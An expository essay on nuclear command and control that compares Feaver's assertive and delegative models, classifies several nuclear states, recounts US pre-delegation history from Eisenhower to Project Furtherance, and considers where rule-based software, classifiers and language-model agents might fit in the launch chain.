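# Assertive and delegative nuclear command, and where automation falls

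## How nuclear forces are commanded, and what automation can mean in them

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links through which a state decides whether to use its nuclear weapons and gets that decision to those who fire them. Specialists usually add communications to the name and shorten it to NC3. Each of the nine states with nuclear weapons runs some version of it, and the American version is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that the American version comprises some 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces it to the radar lines of the 1950s and describes a patchwork that grew programme by programme.

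The political scientist Peter Feaver sorted nuclear command arrangements into two types. Under assertive control, political leaders keep both the decision to fire and the means of carrying it out. Under delegative control, lower commanders hold the practical power to fire. Both types describe relations between people, but machines now do part of the work.

### One launch decision, step by step

In the United States, only the president may order nuclear use. According to the Congressional Research Service's brief on launch authority, this power comes from the president's role as Commander in Chief. The president needs nobody's consent, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. In *NC3 Decision Making* (2019), the historian Alex Wellerstein is less sure of the legal basis, pointing out that no American statute names the person who may order nuclear use and that the rule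 is a policy written down in 1948.

Feaver separates cases in which the military wakes the president from cases in which the president wakes the military. In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) uses that division to describe the whole process and notes that planners built the system around the first case, a surprise attack.

When a missile lifts off, American satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of the rocket plume almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to three places: NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can detect the missile in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after launch.

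During assessment, officers at NORAD and STRATCOM judge how likely it is that an apparent attack is real. They compare two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, because a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. This check guards against false alarms, which American warning systems produced several times during the Cold War. But it takes time, and a president may have to choose before radar data are available.

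**Advice.** Officials join an emergency conference in rising order of rank and bring in the president if the warning holds up. In a massive surprise attack, they would go to the president immediately. STRATCOM's commander would probably brief the president on the options. It is unclear whether the president's order then has to pass through the secretary of defense. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) collects testimony on both sides, including from former secretary William Perry, who says the secretary has no authority to stop the order.

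A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase, the "football", which holds communications equipment and a book of strike options. Planners prepare these options long in advance and keep revising them. The president can pick one, ask STRATCOM to build another, or wait. In a crisis, STRATCOM could build a new option with a handful of weapons, but not one with hundreds of weapons and new objectives. Missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. After allowing for the other steps, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

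To order a nuclear launch, the president reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity but does not launch any weapons. The command center then sends an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long, containing the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove the order is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. Sending it could take a minute.

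Launch crews take sealed cards from a safe and compare them with the codes in the launch order. For land-based missiles, five crews of two officers share control of a squadron of 50 missiles. Each crew enters the plan's number into its launch computer, unlocks the missiles and turns its keys at the set time. Two of the five crews are enough to launch the missiles, so the launch would go ahead even if the other three refused. Land-based missiles can launch about two minutes after the order arrives and submarine missiles after about fifteen, and nobody can recall either kind once launched.

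When the president initiates a nuclear strike, the last steps are much the same as in a response to an attack, but officers would have time to ask why because no incoming missile imposes a deadline.

### The right to fire and the means to fire

Lewis and Tertrais write, "Authority is not the same thing as ability." Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from confusing the two. Use authority is the legal right to order nuclear use, while use capability is the practical ability to fire, with or without that right.

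Only the Prime Minister may authorize a launch from a British missile submarine, but even on an ordinary patrol the crew can fire without that authorization. In *United Kingdom*, Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who once oversaw policy for the British system, explains that the missiles have no coded lock and deduces that each submarine sails with all the information it needs to fire. The UK Defence Journal states that a commander with the support of the crew can launch without anyone transmitting a code. Training, procedure, the need for several people to cooperate, and the crew's own respect for the rule hold them back.

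One complication is the letter that each British Prime Minister writes to the commander of each submarine, which is kept in the commander's safe. The commander may read it only if Britain appears to have suffered a devastating strike, and only after working through a long series of checks. The letter may order retaliation or something else. Until the commander has reason to open it, the letter does not change what the crew may do.

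According to Knight-Boyle, American submarine crews also kept some ability to launch when out of contact until the Pentagon finished installing coded control devices for their missiles in 1997.

A person can also have the authority to launch nuclear weapons without the ability. An American president has full authority to order a launch but cannot carry it out alone. Lewis and Tertrais find that in most if not all nuclear-armed states, the authority sits much higher in the chain of command than the ability. States commonly divide the ability itself by requiring two people to act together at various points in the chain.

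### The always/never dilemma and the third demand

States want their nuclear weapons always to work when the proper authority gives the order, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or on anyone else's orders. Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because many measures that help with one demand make the other harder to meet.

Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), make it a trilemma by adding a third demand, that civilians should control these weapons far more strictly than ordinary ones. This demand does not follow from "never". If a state left the whole decision to one careful general, its weapons might be both dependable and safe from misuse, but civilians would have no control over them. Strict civilian control can also make weapons less ready for use. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the president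 decide whether to move American weapons from civilian to military custody. A bomb in a civilian vault is hard for an officer to misuse, but it also takes longer to load onto an aircraft.

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock in the weapon that supports assertive control. Nobody can arm the weapon without the right code, so in effect part of the capability to use it moves from the crew to whoever holds the code. Modern versions allow only a few tries. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, stresses that a PAL delays use but does not make it impossible, since someone who has the weapon and enough time might get around the lock. Lewis and Tertrais list the United States, Russia, France and Pakistan as the states known to have such controls.

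Requiring a code from outside is reassuring only while someone who holds the code is alive to send it. Decapitation is an attack that kills the leaders who could order retaliation, or cuts them off from their forces. The United States guards against it with spare command posts, some of them aircraft, and one type of aircraft can launch the land-based missiles if the control centers on the ground are out of action. A cheaper option is to authorize commanders in advance, as President Eisenhower did in the 1950s. But an officer who must act after all communications are lost cannot depend on a code from outside. Feaver and Geers conclude that such an officer needs everything required to give a valid order, and could therefore give an invalid one that looked valid to everyone further down the chain of command.

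Designers also have to choose what a force does by default when contact fails. A fail-safe force holds its fire, while a fail-deadly force fires. Narang uses "fail-deadly" more loosely, for any force whose holders could still fire if the leadership were gone, whether or not they would do so by default. The British submarine is hard to classify because its crew can still fire, but the default depends on a letter that no adversary has read. A fail-safe force gives an enemy who knows its default a strong reason to cut its communications.

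Writers use "positive control" and "negative control" inconsistently. Narang uses "positive control" to mean that the holders of weapons can fire them, while Cortino and Murphy pair the term with preventing unauthorized use. "Use capability" and the names of particular locks and procedures are therefore safer terms.

### Three kinds of automation

Automation means having a machine carry out a step of command that a person would otherwise perform. The technology need not be new. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) counts even old rule-based warning software as AI. That is defensible, but it hides differences in how a machine's behaviour is determined and by whom, which matter for command.

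In a rule-based system, an engineer writes down the conditions and the response, for example that the machine should report a missile if a heat source has a certain brightness and moves along a certain kind of path. The same input gives the same output, and someone who reads the rules can work out beforehand what the machine will do, at least in the cases the engineer thought of. Mishra and Reiner note that security planners have historically preferred such systems for nuclear work.

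A trained classifier sorts inputs into categories using a rule that nobody wrote out. Engineers collect examples, label them ("missile launch", "forest fire"), and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. People still choose the examples and the threshold, which is how high a score must be before the alarm sounds. A lower threshold misses fewer real attacks but raises more false alarms, so setting it involves a version of the always/never dilemma. After training, the classifier may always give the same output for the same input, but its response to an input unlike any of the examples remains hard to predict.

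A language-model agent is looser still. A developer trains a model on a very large body of text, then trains it further to follow instructions. The model becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as databases or planning software, and lets it work through a task in many steps. Its behaviour depends on its training, the installing organization's instructions, the user's request and any documents it retrieves. Several groups of people therefore influence what it does, and some of them may know nothing about the task.

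Each kind could enter the chain at different steps:

| Step | Written rules | Trained classifier | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Match heat and trajectory to those of a missile | Tell a launch from other heat sources | Little obvious use |
| Assessment | Check whether two kinds of sensor agree | Flag unusual patterns across many sensors | Summarize intelligence for warning officers |
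| Advice | Look up prepared options | Estimate an adversary's next move | Draft and compare new options |
| Decision | Release weapons when stated conditions hold | Supply the finding on which such a rule acts | Choose an option, if a state allowed it |
| Order | Encrypt and send the message | Detect a faulty message | Turn a leader's choice into a draft order |
| Crew action | Check codes, load targets, fire at a set time | Predict equipment failures | Operate launch software, if given access |

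Automation is used mostly near the top of the chain of command. Mishra and Reiner describe rule-based software that identifies launches for human operators to validate, and a NORAD system called Pathfinder that merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. They expect the next advances in decision support, which is automation that informs or advises the people who decide but cannot fire weapons. Groups of agents would generate and weigh courses of action in seconds. Further down the chain, people are still involved at every important step. Lewis and Tertrais, in their article *Pressing the Button* (2019), accept that parts of the chain may be automated but insist that "there is nothing automatic in the execution of a launch order".

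Automating any of these steps, though, makes it unclear which of Feaver's two types of command results. One answer is that leaders delegate to the machine, which takes the place of the lower commander. Another is that power passes to the people who design the machine and choose its rules, data and thresholds. A third is that leaders have delegated nothing, because a machine that reliably does what they set it to do is a new tool of central control.

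## Assertive and delegative control defined

Feaver developed the distinction in two publications. His book *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) is about civilian control of nuclear weapons in the United States. His article *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (winter 1992/93) applied the same terms to countries that were just then building arsenals. Reliable data on those countries were scarce, so Feaver reasoned from general principles about what would shape their command systems and left testing for later. The vocabulary that analysts now apply to Pakistan or North Korea therefore comes from the study of one rich and unusually well-documented democracy, and some of the vocabulary's difficulties stem from that origin.

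Under assertive control, leaders keep charge of both the process of deciding to fire and the physical weapons, while under delegative control they leave both largely to the weapons' custodians. The political scientist Arceneaux (2015) points out in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* that these are two ends of a scale, and real arsenals can fall anywhere between them.

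### Practical power, not legal right

In *Guarding the Guardians*, Feaver calls delegation "a bequeathal of de facto power to an otherwise subordinate element". "De facto" means in practice, whatever the law says, and "otherwise subordinate" means that the recipient still takes orders on everything else. "Bequeathal" is apt because a bequest takes effect when the giver dies, and the designers of these systems worry most about the leadership being killed.

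Control is defined by the ability to use a weapon rather than the legal right to use it, because ability bears more directly on the always/never dilemma. If a submarine captain has everything needed to fire but no right to do so, the state can still retaliate from that boat after losing its capital, but it also runs the risk that the captain fires without an order. If the captain has full legal authority but no means of firing, the state can't retaliate from that boat, but it also avoids that risk. *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux 2019) keeps Feaver's emphasis on ability for this reason. By this test, the British submarine force is delegative, even though only the Prime Minister may order a launch.

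Authority still matters indirectly. An officer who has the means to fire but believes in the rules will probably wait for permission, and permission given in advance removes that restraint. Feaver wanted analysts to estimate how a nuclear organization "might in fact behave, particularly during a crisis", and that behaviour depends on both what officers can do and what they think they are allowed to do.

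Even careful writers sometimes confuse the authority to launch nuclear weapons with the ability to launch them. Arceneaux says he measures ability, yet he describes decentralized control as launch authority that leaders grant in advance. This confusion can lead writers to misclassify a country. For example, President Eisenhower's advance instructions gave his commanders authority, but how far they already had the means to launch is a separate question.

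A lock such as a permissive action link can also be misleading evidence of assertive control, because much depends on who keeps the code. Arceneaux adds code management to his definitions in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* (2021). Even a good lock is compatible with delegative control if local commanders can disable it without asking anyone.

### When communications fail

If an attack cuts the links between the capital and the forces, crews under assertive control don't receive the order, code or missing component they are waiting for. Each check on a launch order can also block a genuine one, so probably nobody fires. Arceneaux calls this failing safe only if the designers intended it. A force fails impotent if the leaders wanted it to retaliate and the disruption prevented that, although an outside observer would see no launch in either case.

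Under delegative control, crews have what they need to fire, and Arceneaux expects them to do so by default. But the sealed letters on British submarines show that this prediction about people is uncertain. A more exact claim is that the leaders of a delegative state no longer determine what happens once the communication links fail.

Assertive control makes nuclear forces less reliable. They take longer to get ready, which exposes them to decapitation and to preemption, an attack on the weapons themselves. Leaders who choose delegative control accept a higher risk of launches they did not want. Some of these would be accidents caused by bad handling or bad design. In others, an officer would decide to fire, perhaps in defiance of the chain of command, or perhaps because enemy troops were about to overrun the position and the only choice seemed to be to use the weapons or lose them. Arceneaux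 classifies all such decisions as unauthorized use, even when the officer has lawful launch authority and fires without consulting anyone. "Unwanted" would be a better word in that case, since the leaders authorized the launch in advance, in general terms.

### From whether to when

In 2019 Arceneaux and Narang both argued that analysts should ask when a state delegates the ability to use nuclear weapons, rather than whether it does. Military crews, not political leaders, fly the bombers and turn the launch keys, and they cannot deliver a weapon they are unable to use. Any state that fires a nuclear weapon must therefore give its crews that ability at some point. Narang includes himself among those who had relied too heavily on the assertive and delegative categories, which he used extensively in an earlier book.

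Pakistan shows why the change of question is useful. In 2015 Arceneaux classed Pakistan as strongly delegative because its officers could quickly assemble and release weapons, though he noted that the weapons seemed to be dispersed in peacetime. His later work puts Pakistan in a new middle category. Accurate descriptions of the arsenal in peacetime and in wartime would point to opposite types.

The claim that every state delegates stretches the word when a crew receives the ability to fire only together with the order to fire. Such a crew can obey or refuse, but it cannot start a nuclear war on its own, so Feaver's "bequeathal" of power hardly describes its position. A British crew, by contrast, has the ability to fire throughout its patrol. Narang would call both arrangements delegation, so "very late" in his scheme can mean "not before the order".

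Narang identifies four points when a state might delegate: in peacetime, early in a conflict, in the middle, and at the end. The states that might delegate in the middle are those that would reveal or test a weapon to frighten a powerful ally into helping them. One example is Israel in the 1973 war, when Defense Minister Moshe Dayan allegedly ordered an operational check of the weapons and wanted the United States to notice it. Another is South Africa in the 1980s, whose plans ranged from inviting Western officials to see a bomb to detonating one as a demonstration. Narang doubts that Israel delegated anything in 1973, and a state with this strategy might never give its military the ability to use the weapons.

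Arceneaux drops the middle and keeps three types. He tells them apart by three kinds of control, which he calls administrative, physical and technical:

| | Assertive | Conditional | Delegative |
|---|---|---|---|
| When use capability passes down | Late in a crisis | Early in a crisis | In peacetime |
| Administrative controls | The centre keeps use capability | The centre keeps it in peacetime and lets go in a crisis | Lower commanders have it throughout |
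| Physical controls | Warheads apart from missiles and aircraft, at scattered sites | Components separate but close together | Complete weapons, mounted and ready |
| Technical controls | Extensive coded locks or equivalents | Locks that crews can bypass | Few or none |
| Main danger | Decapitation | Unintended escalation | Accidental or unauthorized use |

Administrative controls determine who may prepare and release weapons, and how strictly standing procedures limit them. Physical controls, such as keeping warheads apart from missiles, need no electronics, because a crew without a warhead cannot fire a nuclear weapon. Technical controls include permissive action links and permissive enable systems; the latter prevent the crew from launching the missile. A state without such devices can fit mechanical locks to its weapons, or lock small ones, such as artillery shells, inside a container.

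The conditional type is the main addition to Feaver's scheme, and its dangers arise during the shift from assertive to delegative control. An adversary who sees warheads being loaded onto missiles may mistake a defensive step for the start of an attack and strike first. Officers also gain considerable influence over nuclear matters just as politicians may be trying to calm the crisis. Everyone has little reliable information during this shift. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, concludes that an opponent can make nuclear use more likely by approaching the red lines of a state with this type of control, even without crossing them.

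### Placing five states

Narang puts the United States and Britain at the peacetime end. Both trusted their procedures and personnel enough to let crews hold usable weapons day to day. American bomber crews on airborne alert in the early Cold War could physically deliver their bombs. Short-range American weapons in Europe had few controls before permissive action links arrived in the 1960s. American missile submarines could fire without contact with their government, and British submarines still can. Narang thinks the danger for such states is complacency and the slow build-up of risk. His example is from 2007, when the Air Force mistakenly loaded six nuclear weapons onto a B-52 at Minot air base in North Dakota and flew them to Louisiana. Arceneaux reports that they sat unprotected there for about ten hours before anyone noticed.

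Narang's placement of the United States looks partly out of date. He writes that no other power seems to delegate to the extent the United States "did and does", but his examples come from the Cold War, before the submarine missiles had their coded devices. Arceneaux's indicators are mixed for today's force. American missiles are kept ready to launch with their warheads mounted, which is delegative, but crews receive the codes that unlock them only with the launch order, which is assertive. If the distinction rests on the ability to use the weapons, the codes should outweigh the readiness, and the United States now belongs much nearer the assertive end than Narang puts it.

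Narang counts Pakistan and North Korea as early delegators. By most accounts, Pakistan stores the components of its weapons separately in peacetime, under tight central control. Narang expects this to change if the Indian army mobilizes on the border. Crews would fit warheads to the Nasr, a short-range missile meant for use against advancing troops, and prepare to move it toward the front. After that, there might be little to physically stop them from firing, even if the rules still required an order from the top. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, has suggested that Pakistan must design at least this part of its force to fail deadly. Narang writes that the country might then have ten red lines instead of one, because every brigadier with a Nasr battery and no contact with headquarters would have to judge alone whether the state's survival was at stake. Pakistan might hold back its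 long-range missiles for longer.

The case for North Korea is weaker. Narang argues that the country's communications are poor, that an American attack could cut them at the outset, and that it "would not be irrational" for Kim Jong Un to hand over use capability early. This gives Kim a reason to delegate but is not evidence that he has arranged to do so. Arceneaux classifies North Korea the same way because its doctrine stresses striking first and there is no sign of technical locks. However, the clearest document he cites, a North Korean law of 2022, points toward central control. It gives the president of State Affairs "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons, but does not establish who would have the means to use them.

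China is at the late end. It has traditionally kept its warheads in a central depot and a few outlying sites, away from the missiles, and every step up in readiness apparently needs approval from the chair of the Central Military Commission. Chinese missile units reportedly practise releasing and fitting warheads under the conditions that would follow a nuclear attack, which suggests that they expect to wait until then to do it. Narang concludes that, as of 2019, the land-based units would get the ability to fire only along with the order. A Chinese missile submarine, however, would most likely leave port with its warheads already mounted.

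A single label for each country is a simplification. In Narang's view, India may keep its land-based missiles under central control until the end, while its submarine crews gain the ability to use their weapons as soon as they go to sea. Arceneaux classes Russia as conditional, partly because it stores warheads apart from its ballistic missiles in peacetime. That description fits many of its shorter-range weapons but not the intercontinental missiles it keeps on alert.

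The evidence for all of these placements is thin, and asking "when" has made the problem worse in one respect. Analysts can study peacetime arrangements, but Narang and Arceneaux are classifying a changeover that would happen in a crisis, and states rarely leave their peacetime postures. Narang admits that he and others have often inferred a country's command system from its nuclear strategy, which makes it circular to then explain the command system by the strategy. Arceneaux has more evidence for India, Pakistan and South Africa, where he interviewed dozens of officials, though officials may want their arrangements to look both safer and readier than they are. Confidence should probably be highest for Britain, whose system Gower has described publicly as an insider. It can be fair for China's older land-based force, and it should be low for North Korea.

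### Centre and periphery, civilians and soldiers

How far down the chain of command the ability to use nuclear weapons sits is a separate question from whether the people who have it are soldiers. People often conflate the two when they sum up Feaver's distinction as civilians keeping control of the weapons or the military getting it. In the American case that Feaver started from, the answers mostly coincide because the centre is a civilian president and the periphery is the armed forces, but they may differ in other countries.

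Earlier work in this tradition counted the military's obedience to civilians among the signs of a command type. Arceneaux leaves obedience out of the measure. Including it assumes that civilians are clearly in charge, which is not true everywhere. It also spoils any test of whether relations between civilians and soldiers help cause one type of command or the other, because the supposed cause would already be part of the effect. Feaver's 1992/93 article, for example, claims that stable relations go with delegative command and volatile ones with assertive command. In 2015 Arceneaux found the reverse in South Asia, with assertive command in India, where the army has never attempted a coup, and delegative command in Pakistan, where it has repeatedly taken power. Settling that disagreement requires measuring obedience and centralization separately.

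Pakistan is the obvious test of whether the two axes are distinct. The prime minister formally chairs its National Command Authority, but the military-run Strategic Plans Division has practical control over nuclear use. Arceneaux noted in 2015 that the country had spent most of its nuclear history under military dictatorship. Civilians largely lack control, in peace and in war. Yet in peacetime the arsenal is highly centralized. Headquarters holds it, and a brigadier in the field cannot fire. When the Nasr batteries deploy in a crisis, the ability to fire passes from the generals to the brigadiers. This is a large shift from centre to periphery, with almost no change on the civilian–military axis. An analyst who used only the shorthand would miss the shift that Narang considers dangerous.

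The periphery can also be civilian. India has spread the components of its weapons among civilian agencies, so people well outside the prime minister's office, and outside the armed forces, have had custody of them. They held parts rather than working weapons, which falls short of use capability. In the United States, the centre is partly military, since a military command centre sends out the unlocking codes.

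In the definition of assertive control, "political leaders" should therefore mean whoever governs, whether civilian or military, as it does in Arceneaux's 2015 paper. By that definition, Pakistan's peacetime system is assertive. It mostly does not meet the separate requirement of civilian control, which Feaver and Geers added to the always/never dilemma.

### Where a machine would fit

Feaver's word "element", read literally, could include a device. "Subordinate" suggests a person, since it usually describes someone who takes orders and might disobey them. Much of the theory assumes such a person. Unauthorized use requires someone who decides to fire, and delegative states, in Arceneaux's account, depend almost entirely on the professionalism of their officers, which a device does not have. But the definition strictly requires only de facto power, and accidental launches, which need no disobedient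 officer, already count among the drawbacks of delegation.

Existing hardware is only a partial guide. A permissive action link can only block the use of a weapon, and nobody calls it the leader's delegate. A device that could release weapons by itself under certain conditions would come much closer to having use capability.

Narang and Arceneaux's timing argument also relies on the premise that every state must delegate because military crews have to deliver the weapons. That premise would fail if leaders could fire through machinery alone, since a state could in principle use its weapons without ever giving the capability to anyone below. Alternatively, switching on the machinery could count as an extreme form of peacetime delegation. Which description fits depends on whether the machinery is a subordinate element, and the timing argument cannot resolve that question.

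A machine also has no obvious place on either axis. Its location reveals little about whether it belongs to the centre or the periphery, because a computer on a submarine might respond only to signals from the capital, and a computer in the capital might run on settings that nobody there understands. Arceneaux's treatment of locks suggests a better test, which is who can change or override the settings. The machine itself is neither civilian nor military, but the people who build, set and maintain it may be officers, civil servants or employees of a private firm. An engineer at a contractor is a civilian, but giving that engineer power over nuclear weapons would not be civilian control in Feaver's sense.

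## Pre-delegation to officers, and what makes an order a delegation

Pre-delegation is authority that a leader gives lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if stated conditions arise. American presidents gave it in writing from the 1950s. Historians had known of the practice for years, but documents about it only began to appear with the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The Archive, a research centre that presses for the release of secret American records, has since obtained enough of them to show roughly what authority the presidents delegated and what they tried to keep.

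### Eisenhower's instructions

In the mid-1950s the United States had almost no early warning and no quick way to get a presidential order to the forces. General Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command's bombers, had argued in 1950 that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington. According to Knight-Boyle, President Eisenhower asked his advisers at a meeting in February 1956 to imagine a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack, and asked whether that commander would not use every weapon at hand.

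That April Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In May 1957 he approved a broader authorization, for emergencies in which "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a presidential decision. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, a draft from that February held in the online archive The President and the Bomb, limited any use to the necessary weapons and military targets and required an immediate report to the president. The State and Defense Departments then spent more than two years turning the authorization into instructions for particular commanders.

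Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions himself, and *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes his role. At a meeting in June 1958 he objected that giving authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that the need for speed might require more delegation. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried that allied governments would find out and try to restrict American nuclear use, or even expel American forces. In response, Eisenhower wanted the instructions kept secret. Only six or seven top commanders would read them, and each would certify that he had shown them to nobody. That December Eisenhower insisted that the commanders not pass the authority down without his approval, for example to the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe. In November 1959 he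 asked Thomas Gates, then deputy secretary of defense, to brief the commanders so that all would be "of one mind as to the letter and the spirit".

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, put the result into memoranda to each commander. The one for Strategic Air Command, which the State Department published as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, is still partly secret. In it the Chiefs call the recipients "Authorizing Commanders" and tell them to make sure nobody assumes the authority "through accident or misinformation". The authority lasts only until it is possible to reach the president or a successor.

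McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, gave the clearest account of the substance in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964). By then Johnson had approved an updated version, which he understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's. It covered four emergencies:

| Emergency | Duty to contact the president | Permitted targets |
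|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States through air or space | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Retaliation after a nuclear attack on the United States | Every effort | The Soviet Union |
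| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Every effort that does not endanger the command | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Bundy noted that commanders had more latitude where the explosions would hit only military forces. Eisenhower considered such decisions "a very much less serious matter". Feaver and Geers also find the case for pre-delegation much stronger for defensive weapons, because these weapons are useful only for a very short time and would explode mainly over the United States and Canada.

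In the emergency involving forces abroad, the assault did not have to be nuclear. Burr concludes that if Warsaw Pact troops had overwhelmed American forces in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower had therefore delegated the power to start a nuclear war as well as the power to respond to a nuclear attack.

### The commanders and their critics

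Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven commanders, all three- or four-star generals or admirals, held authority to launch nuclear weapons. Their accounts of it varied. LeMay believed he had it in practice. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy the planes before they took off, a case that none of the four emergencies covered. His successor, General Thomas Power, told Congress he had "conditional authority". During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, General Lauris Norstad, the allied commander in Europe, had prior permission to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe.

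Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions in place, although Bundy warned him within days of his inauguration that "a subordinate commander" facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara concluded after the Cuban crisis that pre-delegation was against the American interest. In January 1963 he told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 he recommended the updated instructions to Johnson. He may have seen no other protection against decapitation that was ready in time, but his reasons are not in the public record.

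### Project Furtherance

By 1964 the instructions had the code name Furtherance. At a meeting on 14 October 1968, Johnson's advisers unanimously asked him to change them. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) centres on the notes of that meeting. If the president died or disappeared during an attack, the existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which of the two countries was responsible.

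The advisers proposed that commanders be able to make a limited response against the right country, and that they answer a conventional attack with conventional forces. They also wanted to separate the instructions from a reference paper on American nuclear agreements with other governments. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, said of the old arrangement, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the changes the next day.

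The 1968 notes are hard to reconcile with Bundy's 1964 summary, in which commanders could retaliate only against the Soviet Union, and could not strike it if the attack had been on forces abroad. The American war plan probably explains the discrepancy over China. Its first version, from 1960, called for a single massive attack on the whole Soviet bloc, including China. Presidents could later exempt a country from the attack, but Burr infers that the 1964 instructions contained no exemption for China. A commander with permission to strike the Soviet Union might therefore have triggered an attack on both. If so, the war planners had already decided much of what the president was delegating. The discrepancy over conventional attacks remains unexplained.

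Johnson's revision made the orders safer by leaving more decisions to the officers. Previously, a commander had to establish that an attack was under way and that the president was unavailable, and the plan then determined the size and targets of the response. Now the commander also had to work out who had attacked, with what kind of weapon, and how much force to respond with. Burr's description of the old response as "nearly automatic" refers to the officers' lack of options, since people would still have carried out every step. The new instructions also set out how a commander's "personal authority" would pass to someone else if the commander was unavailable.

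### What is known about the years since

In 1976 the government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of the pre-delegation that dated from the 1950s. The analyst Bruce Blair, in studies cited by the National Security Archive, found that pre-delegation continued at least through the late 1980s, so the government does not seem to have revoked all of it.

Feaver and Geers wrote in 2017 that the public does not know whether any pre-delegation survives, but Knight-Boyle writes that presidents cut it back until they had eliminated it. The last formal authority appears to have ended in 1992. It allowed the commander of NORAD to use low-yield weapons to defend American or Canadian territory, under severe restrictions and after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually recognized that "the risks outweighed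 the benefits". Better warning and communications had also made pre-delegation less necessary.

Knight-Boyle's account is plausible, and Kehler was in a position to know. But no released document shows that pre-delegation ended, and in 2001 the Defense Department's representative apparently opposed full release of Eisenhower's instructions because parts of them related to war plans still in effect. A president also wouldn't need new legislation to bring pre-delegation back. According to the legal study *Authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*, the president may delegate this power down the chain of command "virtually without limitation". Presidents are supposed to publish their delegations in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but they never did so for nuclear weapons.

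### Succession, devolution and conditional orders

Pre-delegation is easy to confuse with other ways of coping with a missing president. Under succession, the whole office passes to the vice president, then the Speaker of the House, then the president pro tempore of the Senate, then cabinet members in a fixed order. Feaver and Geers think this would be too slow in a nuclear war, which could kill many of these people at once. They also doubt that more than a handful would be ready to manage such a war.

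Devolution transfers only command of the armed forces, from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the highest-ranking officer left. It is quicker but legally doubtful, because civilian leaders would probably not agree to hand the military so much power automatically, and the Supreme Court might not allow it. If communications failed, recovered and failed again, several people might each believe they were in command, a problem Feaver and Geers call "multiple presidents".

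Under pre-delegation, by contrast, the president remains in office and gives certain officers one power, for stated emergencies, until they can reach the president again. Officials sometimes confused these arrangements. When the Joint Chiefs briefed Johnson on Furtherance in March 1964, his military aide noted that without a president or vice president "the power is in McNamara's hands". This described devolution, and it contradicted the law of succession, which put the Speaker next in line because the country had no vice president at the time.

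A conditional order differs from permission to act. Suppose a general tells a unit to attack at six o'clock unless it hears otherwise. The general has already decided to attack, and the unit only has to watch the clock. Eisenhower's commanders had permission to use nuclear weapons but no order to do so. The difference is a matter of degree, however, because whoever receives a conditional order still has to decide whether the condition holds. Concluding that nobody can find the president takes a good deal of judgement, unlike reading a clock. Feaver and Geers describe pre-delegated instructions as a substitute for the orders that the president would presumably have given. That description fits the old Furtherance orders better than it fits the discretion in Eisenhower's text.

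### Fine control on paper

Feaver and Geers see advantages in pre-delegation. An enemy cannot disarm the country by killing its leaders, and the officers who retaliate act lawfully. The president can make the conditions as strict or loose as desired, and can resume command when communications recover. Pre-delegation also costs almost nothing, whereas communications that could survive every imaginable attack would be prohibitively expensive.

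The political scientist Paul Bracken argues in *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* (Bracken, 2019) that pre-delegation also settles who is in charge. Without it, the power to launch might fall by accident to whichever units could still communicate, and these scattered "islands" would make it very hard to negotiate an end to the war. This benefit depends on a clear ranking among the officers who hold the authority, though, because seven commanders who had lost touch with one another could become separate islands themselves.

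The main objection to pre-delegation is that a commander who can give a valid launch order without Washington can also make an unauthorized launch look authorized. The crews who receive the order cannot tell whether the commander tried to call the president or whether an attack took place.

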